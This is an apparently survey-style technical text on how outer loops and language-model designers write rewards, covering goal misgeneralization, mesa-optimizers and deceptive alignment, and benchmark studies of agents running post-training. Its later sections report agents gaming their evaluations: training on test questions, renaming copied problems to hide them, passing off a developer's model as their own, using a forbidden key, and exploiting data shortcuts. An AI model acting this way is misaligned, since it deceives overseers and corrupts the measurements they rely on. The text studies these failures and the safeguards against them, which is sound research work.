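**The designer has learned the wrong goal.** It steers learners towards something that happened to coincide with a high outer score during the designer's training. Discarding one bad reward doesn't help, because the designer will produce another like it.

### Where a wrong goal could come from

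*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives the general argument that training can produce a model with the wrong goal. Some models may score well in training because they search for actions or plans that rate highly on an internal objective. Such a model is a mesa-optimizer, and the training process is the base optimizer, which scores models on the base objective. Nobody writes the internal objective, and if two possible internal objectives recommend the same behaviour in every training situation, they earn the same score, so training cannot use the score to select the right one. A model is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective only on the training data. Deceptive alignment is a special case in which the model represents the base objective and pursues it only as a means to something else.

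In a two-level system, the outer loop is the base optimizer, and the designer is the model that might have an objective of its own.

The best-known experiments concern ordinary agents. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right end, then moved it to random places. The agents still skilfully reached the end of the level, often without the coin. The paper counted these runs separately from those in which the agent died or got stuck, since an agent that dies early hasn't shown what it was heading for.

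Agents that saw more randomly placed coins in training made the mistake less often. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that a little variety can be enough, since an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level also handled coins placed anywhere in it.

Without a baseline, a success rate can hide the problem. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the right end got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

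*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) defines goal misgeneralization as when an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, as if it were pursuing a different goal. This definition applies to a designer if we treat the rewards it sets as its actions and the learning subordinate as its environment, which is how Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele trained theirs. Suppose a designer writes rewards for CoinRun levels and has only seen the coin at the right end. It would get a high outer score by rewarding movement to the right. Given a level with the coin in the middle, it might reward the same movement again, and its subordinates would run skilfully past the coin. If the subordinates learned nothing, the designer would also have failed, but the failure wouldn't reveal any goal.

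Experiments support only part of this. The CoinRun results show that reinforcement learning can produce agents that competently pursue the wrong thing. Zheng and colleagues' reward anticipated a change every 250 episodes, which shows that a designer can pick up a regularity in its training conditions, although they didn't test the reward on another schedule. The claim that a designer would keep steering towards such a proxy in new conditions extrapolates from agents to designers, which is fairly natural if reinforcement learning also trained the designer. The claim that the designer would do this by searching for rewards that serve an internal objective is conjecture. CoinRun doesn't establish that even an agent searches internally, because an agent with a habit of moving right behaves just like one that plans to reach the right-hand end. Deceptive alignment in a designer is even more speculative.

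Freezing the designer's weights and having it write a new objective for the new conditions can show whether the old reward or the designer is at fault. If new subordinates trained on that objective do well, the old reward had extrapolated badly. If they skilfully reach the same wrong outcome, the designer is at fault. The test doesn't apply to an evolved table of numbers, because nothing that could write a new table remains after the search. It is also of little use for a network like Zheng and colleagues', which computes each reward from the agent's history, because the designer and the reward are the same network.

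### New controls

Learned rewards can transfer better than learned policies. Zheng and colleagues tested this in Random ABC, the grid world where their reward leads an agent to try object A before settling on the best object.

They used the finished reward to train new agents from random weights. Some had reversed controls, so left meant right and up meant down. Others had four diagonal moves as well as the usual ones. The reward helped both groups, as it had helped the Q-learning agents mentioned earlier.

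The study also compared the learned reward with two kinds of transferable policy. MAML learns starting weights from which a policy can adapt to a task in a few updates. RL² trains a network with memory to adapt over a whole lifetime. With the original controls, RL² did better than the learned reward because its policy could already navigate, though agents trained on the reward eventually reached about the same level. The learned reward did better than MAML. With reversed controls, both transferred policies did poorly.

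The learned reward depends on how the agent's situation changes, not on which action changed it, so each new agent can learn the controls while using the same reward. The transferred policies were tied to the old controls. Zheng and colleagues could compare rewards with policies only under reversed controls, because neither policy can run with extra actions or a different learning algorithm. They describe the result as generalization to changed dynamics, but the room, the objects and the range of values stayed the same, so it gives little evidence about how the reward would work if the physics or the task changed.

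### Changed physics

The method in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, called GERS, tunes a reward for robots whose physics will differ from that in training. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy for 30 million steps on the task's own reward, in a single simulated environment with normal physics.
2. Draw 60 candidate rewards. Each adds a weighted sum of the robot's state and action variables to the task's reward. The weights come from CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples from a bell-shaped distribution and keeps moving and reshaping it towards the best candidates.
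3. Train a copy of the current policy on each candidate for 81,920 steps, still with normal physics.
4. Score each copy on the task's own reward in 25 validation environments, where two physical quantities, such as torso mass and floor friction, lie between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values.
5. Update the distribution, make the best copy the new starting policy, and repeat from step 2 for up to 100 rounds.

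The subordinate never trains in the validation environments, and the outer loop receives only a score from them. This would suit a developer of security-testing software whose client will report how well the software did on a private network but won't share the logs. Domain randomization, the usual alternative, needs full access because the policy trains in all 26 environments. The final test used 100 new environments, and the table gives the average return over five runs.

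| Task | Normal physics only | Domain randomization | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

GERS beat the plain policy on all four tasks and was roughly level with domain randomization. None of the differences is statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, which required a p-value below 0.00625. With five runs in each group, no difference could have met that threshold, because the lowest p-value this rank test can produce is 2/252, or 0.0079. GERS reached that minimum against the plain policy on InvertedPendulum and Hopper, where every GERS run beat every plain run. With six runs per group, the minimum would have been 2/924, or 0.0022.

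It is less clear that the reward caused the gain. GERS trains up to 6,000 copies of the policy for a total of about 490 million steps and repeatedly keeps the copy with the best validation score. This selection might improve the policy even if every copy were trained on the original reward, and the paper lists the lack of such a control among its limitations. The policy also carries over from round to round, so the final reward alone might not produce it (the warm-start problem again). The test scores are for that policy, not for new learners trained on the final reward.

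The policies were also tested with quantities up to 4.5 times normal. They still did well on most tasks when only one of the two quantities went outside the tuning range, but performance dropped sharply when both did.

### Learned update rules

An outer loop can learn an agent's whole update rule, not just its reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) used meta-gradients to train a network, LPG, that serves as this rule. LPG outputs how much more or less likely each action should become. It also sets targets for 30 numbers that the agent predicts in every situation. The numbers have no preset meaning, but after training they carried information about future rewards.

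LPG receives the reward, the discount, a signal for the end of the episode, the agent's predictions and the probability of the chosen action. Its inputs don't include the screen or which action the agent chose, so it can train agents in completely different environments. Oh and colleagues trained it on 15 toy environments, most of which were small grid worlds, and then used it on Atari games. It outperformed A2C, a standard algorithm designed by people, on most of the toy environments. On Atari, its agents exceeded human scores in 14 games, but A2C was better overall. LPG beat A2C on Tutankham, learned slowly on Breakout and settled too early on a poor policy in Yars' Revenge.

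The rule transferred a long way, from toy environments to Atari games, but people still had to choose settings such as the learning rate for those games. Results on Atari improved quickly as the number of toy environments grew. The kind of environment also mattered, and adding simple chains in which the first action determines a reward at the very end helped significantly.

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, published in *Nature*) describes a much larger successor, DiscoRL. The researchers trained one version, Disco57, on the 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark and tested it on two unseen collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. DiscoRL matched or outperformed the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, including some that were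 not used in its training. It also worked for agents with far more parameters and data than those used to discover it. As with LPG, training on more environments, and more varied ones, gave better results.

The way the outer loop searches also affects transfer. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on the same components of reinforcement learning. One method trained a neural network as a black box. Another trained a second network, or fitted a formula, to imitate the first. A third had a language model, GPT o3-mini, propose code, starting from a human-written algorithm. The outer loop ran on a simulated robot or on four small arcade games, and the tests also covered other robots and games.

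The language model's proposals for limiting how far one update can change the policy performed worst in the training environments but best in new ones. They stayed close to PPO, the widely used algorithm the search started from, so they kept much of its generality. The proposals for an optimizer with many more inputs failed badly in one version, though that may be due more to o3-mini, an early 2025 model, than to the approach. In another version, the best proposal was almost identical to the existing optimizer Adam and generalized better than the black box, which had overfit.

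Goldie and colleagues tuned settings such as the learning rate separately for each test environment, which gave the proposals an advantage in these comparisons. They also ran each outer loop only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Copying a black-box network into a new one of the same size often improved transfer a little and required no further experience, so it is worth trying for a learned reward network too.

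### When a useful step becomes the goal

A reward can fail on an unchanged task once a learner becomes good enough to exploit it. Designed rewards often include a bonus for useful intermediate states, such as holding the key in DoorKey, because this speeds up learning. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small bonus of this kind can lead to the worst possible policy. They distinguish a state's reward, which is what the state is worth in itself, from its value, which includes everything it leads to.

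Their example has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step.
- The intermediate state has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- The goal has a large reward, $M$, and the agent then returns to the common state.

With $\epsilon = 1/98$ and $M = 20$, the agent spends 98 steps on average in the common state and one step in each of the others, so a full round takes 100 steps and earns 19. The best policy therefore averages 0.19 per step.

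Suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 1, a twentieth of the goal's reward. Going round earns $(1 + 20)/100 = 0.21$ per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. An agent that optimizes the designed reward will stay there forever, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible. Any reward above about 0.2 for the intermediate state has the same effect.

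Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion with a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*,$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value of each state under the best policy, and $\hat{r}$ is the reward the agent receives. With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.06. They prove that, in this example, any fixed degree of confusion is enough if $M$ is large and $\epsilon$ small.

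Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. They haven't proved this in general, but they cite an agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Human feedback makes it easy to mistake value for reward, because people prefer steps that lead somewhere good. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by where they lead, the standard method of fitting a reward to their choices recovers the value instead of the reward.

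An outer loop can make the same mistake because it selects whatever speeds up learning. It would reject the reward in the example if its learners found the trap, since the outer score would drop to −1. But learners that train only briefly may never find it, and the reward will then fail for someone who uses a stronger learner or trains for longer. A safer way to encourage progress is to reward the change in a potential, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $s$ is the old state and $s'$ the new one. Staying put then adds no reward, and the added rewards sum to zero when the learner returns to the state it started from.

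### Rewards that help for a while

*How Should an Agent Practice?* (Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a reward that suits one stage. Its agent alternates between matches, which count, and practice, in which it receives only a designed reward. In one test, the agent starts at the left end of a corridor of eight squares with a piece of trash and earns a reward of 1 for taking it to a bin at the right end. If it returns to the left end, it gets another piece.

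Rajendran and colleagues stopped the agent's learning at two points and used the outer loop to find the best practice reward for each. For the beginner at match 1, the reward was higher towards the right end, whether or not the agent was carrying trash. By match 200, the agent reliably delivered one piece, and the best practice reward was highest at the left end without trash. The agent could reach that state only by delivering the trash and coming back, which the beginner's reward would have given it no reason to do.

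To find the right moment for a change, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, compare candidate rewards on copies of the current learner. At checkpoint $t$, they copy its full training state $z_t$, train each copy for a short period $L$ on a different reward $r_k$, and score the copies on the same measure of the real task:

$$J_t(r_k) = \text{Eval}\big(\text{Train}(z_t, r_k, L)\big).$$

All copies start with the same skills, so the comparison doesn't depend on which reward was given the better learner. Comparing $K$ rewards at $M$ checkpoints takes $MKL$ updates, which limits RHyVE, the method, to a handful of candidates. RHyVE repeats the comparisons and acts only if the same reward keeps winning by a clear margin. If one reward wins from the first informative checkpoint onwards, RHyVE uses it throughout. If a later winner replaces an early one, RHyVE switches from the first to the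 second. Otherwise it doesn't change the reward.

The main test was FrankaCabinet, a simulated manipulation task with three candidate rewards. While the learner was weak, the rankings were unstable or favoured a reward for rough progress. Later, a different reward consistently ranked first. Wu and colleagues suggest that a weak policy has not yet reached the states in which the rewards differ. The table compares training methods, with eight runs of each.

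| Training | Peak success | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Task-faithful reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training to match the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Progress reward first, with a short warm-up | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Progress reward first, with a warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Extra training accounts for much of the difference in peak success, but not the difference in final success. Matching the scale of the two rewards raised the peak only to 0.235. The peaks varied widely between runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Simple rules that kept switching rewards during training did worse than using one reward throughout, with peaks between 0.05 and 0.11.

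The results were mixed when language models wrote the candidates. The short warm-up raised peak success from 0.211 to 0.639 in one pool, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in another. The paper gives two different figures for a schedule chosen on separate runs in the second pool, 0.298 and 0.125, so its evidence for that pool is hard to use. Every method reached the maximum on an easy balancing task, and none made progress on a block-stacking task. RHyVE can therefore show which reward, if any, helps a particular learner next, but not that a reward will train a new learner from scratch. A short $L$ also brings back the short-horizon bias.

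### A test plan

The first test should be a reference run with the original task, dynamics and training length, and a fresh learner of the kind used in tuning. Later runs should change one thing at a time.

| What changes | How to change it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Break each regularity that held in all training tasks, such as the position of the coin, the number of goals or the timing of changes | Subordinates skilfully reach the place that used to be right |
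| Dynamics | Reverse or add controls, then scale one physical quantity at a time | The gain over the task's own reward disappears |
| Learner | Use new seeds, another algorithm and a stronger learner | The designed reward rises while the outer score falls |
| Stage | Start from beginner, half-trained and expert policies, and train well past the original length | The best reward differs between stages, or a good policy gets worse |

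1. **Add two baselines to every condition.** Train one agent on the task's own reward, because the new conditions may simply be harder. Measure how often an agent that ignores the goal reaches it by accident, as the CoinRun follow-up shows.

2. **Record the designed reward as well as the outer score.** If the designed reward is high and the outer score low, the objective pays for the wrong thing. If both are low, the subordinate probably failed to learn, and the run says little about where the objective would have led it.

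3. **Find the cause of each failure.** After a failure on a new task, have the frozen designer write a new objective and train fresh subordinates on it. After a failure at a later stage, copy the learner and compare the rewards from the same checkpoint.

4. **Use enough runs.** Five per condition could not have passed the corrected test in the GERS study, however large the effect. Decide on the number of comparisons first and work out the smallest p-value that the planned runs can give.

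5. **Set some conditions aside.** Once the outer loop has used an environment for tuning, it no longer counts as new. Disco103 could not use ProcGen as an unseen test, for example, because ProcGen was part of its training.

6. **Change two things together at the end.** Single changes show which factor causes a failure, but they can miss failures that need a combination. The GERS policies mostly coped with one extreme physical quantity and did much worse with two.

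## Using a language model as the designer

An evolutionary search gets information about what a task needs only from the results of the agents it trains. A language model can draw on its training text, which includes facts such as that keys open doors and that robots shouldn't fall over, so it can often write a usable reward on the first attempt. But it can also write one that fails badly, and if it controls more than the reward, it can cheat on the outer score directly.

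### The loop and its origins

Most systems of this kind work like the one in the DoorKey example. The model writes a reward function as code, a subordinate trains on it in a short trial, and the model revises the code based on the results. Before each trial, a program checks that the code runs and returns any error messages. After the last round, a new subordinate trains for the full length.

This approach began with Eureka and Text2Reward, both published in 2024. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) summarize both in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. Eureka gives the model the environment's source code, has it write a batch of reward functions and trains a policy on each. It then returns a text summary of the training that tracks each reward term separately, to show which one the policy is optimizing. Text2Reward also produces reward code, but takes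 corrections from people.

Eureka builds each round only on the best reward from the previous round. Chang and colleagues point out that one bad round can therefore lose a good reward permanently. Their own system, R²E, keeps the five best rewards from the whole search. It asks the language model for unusual new designs, cautious repairs of the current best reward, and combinations of two good rewards. When both systems used the same language model, R²E beat Eureka on all six tasks in one robot simulator. On FrankaCabinet, R²E scored 1.00, against 0.38 for Eureka and 0.12 for the environment's original reward, written by human experts. On ShadowHand, however, Eureka scored 4.93, below the experts' 6.94.

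### Flooded rewards and misread interfaces

Wang and colleagues, who ran the DoorKey experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, studied why such rewards fail. One of the most damaging faults they found was reward flooding, in which small rewards for ordinary steps overwhelm the reward for finishing.

Suppose the designer gives the DoorKey agent a reward of 0.2 for every step it spends beside the key. An episode lasts up to 100 steps, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent that stands beside the key throughout collects 100 × 0.2 = 20, while one that goes straight to the goal collects little more than 1. If the trip from the key to the goal takes ten steps, an agent that leaves at step 90 collects 90 × 0.2 + 1 = 19, because it gives up ten rewards of 0.2 to gain 1. Leaving increases the total only if the trip takes fewer than five steps. Staying beside the key is still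 better with the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Wang and colleagues used, since the 100 rewards are then worth about 12.7.

If the designer pays the 0.2 only once, when the agent picks up the key, finishing earns 1.2 and stopping at the key earns 0.2. Wang and colleagues made such one-time bonuses possible by giving the reward function a small memory that lasts for one episode. (A one-time bonus can still change which policy is best in other tasks; only rewards of a special form are certain not to.)

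The flooding they observed was subtler. One function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time. An agent that has rarely reached the goal has little to learn from except the reward for each step.

The model also misread the interface, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for actions or using data fields that did not exist. A fuller description appears to prevent most of these errors. When the prompt listed all seven actions and every field, all the first and final drafts passed an automatic check for them. Less often, the model set bonuses too small to affect learning, which was hard to distinguish from ordinary training problems.

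After each trial run, a program looked for signs of these faults and put a warning into the next prompt.

| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| High reward, low success | Average designed reward above 0.5 and success rate below 20% |
| Reward too weak | Average designed reward below 0.1 and success rate below 10% |
| No more progress | Success rate up by less than 5% after more than 1,000 episodes |

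The warning about progress never appeared in the grid puzzles because the trials lasted only 500 episodes. The thresholds are rules of thumb. The agent beside the key sets off the top warning, as it should, but so does an agent that reliably earns one-time bonuses of 0.3 each for the key and the door and just hasn't found the goal yet.

### What revision achieved

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over ten runs.

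| Task | No designed reward | One draft | Up to three revisions | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |

On LavaGap, where the agent often succeeds without help, every designed reward made the agent perform worse. Designed rewards produced large gains on DoorKey and KeyCorridor, and the extra episodes in the trials don't explain them. With the same total number of episodes, agents without a designed reward finished DoorKey only 4.7% of the time.

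It is less clear that the feedback caused the gains, because the revising model also received a fixed list of common faults to avoid, and the model writing a single draft did not. Wang and colleagues therefore removed parts of the feedback.

| What the model saw when revising | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Results and the fixed list of faults | 87.6 | 70.7 |
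| Results, the list and the warnings | 97.6 | 86.7 |

On KeyCorridor, the fixed list accounts for most of the improvement. The warnings may improve results further, but the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues ran a stricter test in which the model also had the full interface description and the list of faults when it wrote the single draft. Revision started from the same draft with the same random seed. They tested three language models on two tasks, and none of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Revision lowered the average from 52.1% to 46.5% with Haiku on KeyCorridor, and raised it from 84.2% to 99.9% with Claude Opus 5.

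The Opus result is weaker evidence against revision than it seems. Four of the ten runs improved and six tied, so the smallest p-value the test could give was 2/16, or 0.125, which becomes 0.75 after correction for six comparisons. A strong first draft leaves little to repair, so ten runs are too few to detect a small improvement. Still, a small search that generated candidates and kept the best did at least as well as the warnings on both tasks, with the same number of model calls and training episodes.

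The 86.7% for KeyCorridor also looks fragile. Smaller reruns of the standard procedure, with three to five seeds each, averaged between 35% and 71%. In one set, removing the warning about high reward and low success raised the rate from 71% to 100%, which suggests that false alarms had led the model to spoil good rewards. In another, the rate rose from 55.2% to 86.8% after written descriptions of events were removed from the interface. Functions written with those descriptions tended to be too specific.

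### False alarms in locomotion

HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated robots that learn to run or hop. Their tasks have no finish line, so the program recorded a success rate of zero however well they moved. The average reward was around 2,000, so the warning about high reward and low success appeared in every round, and the language model responded by deleting useful terms from the reward.

HalfCheetah scored 2,040 after revision and 2,190 with a single draft. Hopper scored 525 after revision and 882 when it trained on the environment's own reward for the same total number of episodes. Wang and colleagues then replaced the warning with one that compares the robot's return in the two halves of the trial. This stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve the results. Hopper mainly needed longer training, and changing the reward code could not make up for that.

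The designer responded sensibly to a false report about the agent it was supervising, and was not pursuing an unwanted goal. Before connecting a check to an outer loop, it helps to run the check on a reward that is known to work and see whether it raises a false alarm.

### Reward code or training luck

Results vary from run to run because the language model writes a different function each time and because the subordinate's training is itself random. If $f$ is the reward function and $J$ the final score, the total variance splits into two parts:

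$$\mathrm{Var}[J] = \mathrm{Var}_f\big(\mathbb{E}[J \mid f]\big) + \mathbb{E}_f\big(\mathrm{Var}[J \mid f]\big).$$

The first term measures how much the average score differs between functions, and the second measures how much scores vary when the function stays the same. Suppose half of the functions always lead to 100% success and the other half to 0%. The variance is 2,500, and all of it comes from the code. If every function instead succeeds with half of the random seeds and fails with the rest, the variance is still 2,500 but comes entirely from training, so better code helps only in the first case.

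To estimate the shares, Wang and colleagues trained a subordinate on every combination of five functions and five seeds.

| Task | Reward code | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (a robot arm) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The remainder includes functions that work with some seeds and fail with others, which can't be separated from noise with one run per combination. The estimates are also rough. The 95% interval for the code's share runs from 66% to 100% on DoorKey and from 0% to 90% on KeyCorridor.

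Someone working on DoorKey should therefore use the budget for more drafts, while someone working on Hopper should probably use it for training. Comparing two rewards on Hopper with one seed each would give very little evidence about which is better.

### A model that also writes the score

People supply the outer score in Eureka and R²E. Cardenoso and Caarls remove this requirement in LEARN-Opt, which starts from a written description of the system and the task. One module writes candidate rewards. Another trains agents on them and records their states and actions. A third uses the description and the recordings to produce performance measures and a ranking rule, then selects the best candidate. In their experiments, LEARN-Opt did about as well as Eureka or better, even with cheap language models. The average candidate failed, however, so it took several runs to find a good one.

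Having the language model write the performance measure as well as the reward is convenient when nobody knows how to quantify success, but it weakens the outer loop's main protection. The loop catches a bad reward because training on it raises something other than the score. If the model misunderstands the task, it may write the same misunderstanding into both the reward and the measure. For example, if it takes "walk forward" to mean "lean forward", a reward for leaning would rank first and the loop would report success. A performance measure is usually short enough for a person to read, so the easiest safeguard is to have someone approve it before training any candidates.

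### Agents that run the whole post-training

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. When an AI agent runs post-training, the agent is the designer and the base model is its subordinate. The agent has far more freedom than a designer that writes a single function, because it chooses the training examples, the method and sometimes a reward.

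In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked each agent to train a small base model to score higher on a benchmark, with internet access and ten hours on one GPU. They used four base models and seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding, calling software functions, creative writing and health advice. The rules forbade training on the test questions, changing the evaluation code and submitting a different model. A language model inspected each run for violations, and a run that broke the rules got the untrained base model's score.

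In the March 2026 scores, Claude Opus 4.6 led with an average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5%, and the developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1%. Base models given only a few worked examples in the prompt scored 18.1%. Much of what the agents taught was therefore probably the answer format. The agents could do better than the developers on a narrow target. One agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's general-purpose version.

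The designed objective was nearly always a set of examples to imitate. Only Claude agents used reinforcement learning, as a second stage that rewarded correct final answers.

Agents broke the rules in several ways:

- MiniMax M2.5 trained its model on all 448 questions of the science benchmark, repeated ten times, with a comment in the code that the aim was to overfit.
- Opus 4.6 copied coding problems from the test into its training data and, in one case, changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.
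- Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria of the health benchmark and wrote training data to match them.
- In another run, after several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own.
- GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early on that it must not use an available access key to generate training data, and did so hours later. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had by then dropped out of its working context.

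Some cases may have been mistakes. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the function-calling benchmark's test questions, which the benchmark stores in a subset labelled "train".

An audit of newly added agents found 23 violations. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them, in 84 runs. Because it had the highest score, Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents find more ways to cheat. The evidence for this is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no violations.

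The written rules probably prevented a lot of cheating. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) repeated the coding task with a Claude agent after deleting the four rules against specific kinds of cheating. The agent cheated in four of five runs, and one of its models reached 99.4% after two hours. None of their four runs with the rules involved cheating.

### Shortcuts in the data

Most of these violations involve the test questions or the evaluation code. A shortcut can also lie in the data the agent is supposed to learn from. Prasad and colleagues planted a shortcut in each of three prediction tasks. The agent got a training set, a public test set and a program that scored its predictions on the public set. A hidden test set lacked the shortcut.

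In one task, the rows of data come from entities such as users or devices, and the target is

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

The features $x$ predict only the $\beta^\top x$ part of the target. The offset $b_e$ is a random number specific to entity $e$ and independent of the features. Suppose $\beta^\top x = 3$ and $b_e = 2$ for some device. A model that uses only the features predicts 3 and misses by about 2. A program that looks up the device in the training data and averages its targets predicts about 5, with almost no error. This lookup doesn't work on the hidden set, which contains only new devices.

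In another task, the training data contains hidden near-copies of the test rows. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so any lasting score above 50% on the public set comes from fitting that set's particular labels.

Two language-model judges classified 57.1% of the solutions submitted by seven agents as reward hacking. The rate was lowest for Kimi K2.5 (20.8%) and highest for Claude Opus 4.6 (76.1%). Across all agents, it was 82.5% in the task with entities, 72.5% in the one with near-copies and 16.3% in the one with coin flips.

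"Reward hacking" is a strong term for some of this, because the judges' instructions also covered solutions that fitted a poor measure through ordinary optimization, without intent. Averaging by device is sensible if the same devices will come back, and the agents' instructions included a similar experiment in a sample log. The runs with an explicit warning against such shortcuts are therefore better evidence, and their rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

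Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of their runs that both judges flagged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly questioned its method in about a third of its flagged runs but still submitted the result.

In a pilot on PostTrainBench, telling agents to log every experiment reduced cheating from two of three runs to none of three. In the main study, all agents kept a log, and asking them to also judge whether each experiment was valid did not reduce cheating. The cheating rate was 56.3% with this step and 55.6% without it.

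### Whose score is at stake

These failures occur at two different levels, and the remedies differ.

| Behaviour | What it exploits | Effect on the outer score |
|---|---|---|
| The grid-world agent walks in circles for step rewards | The subordinate's objective | Falls |
| The designer trains its model on test questions | The designer's own score | Rises |
| The designer submits a ready-made model | The designer's own score | Rises |
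| The designer's program looks up known devices | The designer's own score | Rises on the public test, collapses on new devices |

In the flooding case, the subordinate exploits a badly written objective, and the designer has an incentive to fix it. In the other cases, the subordinate does what it is trained to do, as when a model memorizes 448 science questions from its training data. Further rounds of revision then make the problem worse, because the outer loop keeps any change that raised the score.

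The difference depends largely on what the designer can access. In DoorKey, the language model wrote one function, which ran with a restricted set of commands, and a separate program counted the successes. The agents in PostTrainBench had a command line, the internet and the test questions. A designer with that much access needs an outer score that it cannot change or see in advance.

### Sealed evaluations

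Two projects from October 2026 protected the outer score in this way. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten agents each spent up to six days and 1,000 GPU-hours on the same 30-billion-parameter base model. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 worked as a team for 104 hours on a 4-billion-parameter model.

| | RSI Arena | Athanor |
|---|---|---|
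| Target the agents knew | No named benchmark | Six development tasks |
| Final test | 20 benchmarks and blind votes by people | Six further tasks whose existence the agents did not know of |
| Protection of the scoring | The organizers score submitted models | A frozen copy of the scoring program outside the agents' reach |
| Test questions in the training data | A search after training | A filter before training |

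RSI Arena also kept the access keys on a separate machine and accepted a model only with a record of the completed training job that produced it. That makes it much harder to pass off a downloaded model as one's own. Afterwards Huang and colleagues searched 37 million training records for the benchmark questions. They counted a question as present if a single record contained at least half of its distinctive eight-word sequences. They found no training on test sets, though some questions had come in with public data, including 189 of the 12,032 in one knowledge benchmark. A search for matching words can't find rephrased questions, so a clean result is good evidence but not proof.

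The best model, trained by GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own post-trained version across 12 benchmarks. This figure rose to 87% after a second stage, in which the agents received people's votes on their models' answers and three more days to train the models.

Votes can't leak in advance, but a designer can still learn what wins them. In the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Huang and colleagues allowed for this in their ratings by modelling the probability that answer A beats answer B as

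$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\ln 10\,(r_A - r_B) + \gamma^\top z\big),$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two models' ratings, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $z$ lists the differences in length, list items, headings and bold text. The weights $\gamma$ absorb the part of the vote that such features can explain.

One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and pushed its model towards longer answers through the training data and the system prompt. This flaw affects both levels, because the subordinate learns from the training data to write at length and the voters reward the designer for it. Longer answers were not always padding, though. The median answer from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens (word fragments) to 508, and the model closed most of its gap with NVIDIA's model even after the adjustment, perhaps because its earlier answers had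 been too short to be useful. Step 5 Preview's model improved considerably with no change in length.

Sealing the test does not protect qualities that the designer was never asked for. The instructions did not mention safety, and after the second stage the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash scored 24.5, up from 2.6, on a test of how much it helps with harmful requests. Its rating among voters had improved. Three other models became safer on the same test.

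In Athanor, the agents could see every scored answer on the development tasks, so they could easily overfit to those tasks. The hidden tasks tested the same six abilities with different material. A filter removed training rows that shared at least half of the 13-word sequences in any test question, including the hidden ones, and the agents saw only how many rows it had removed.

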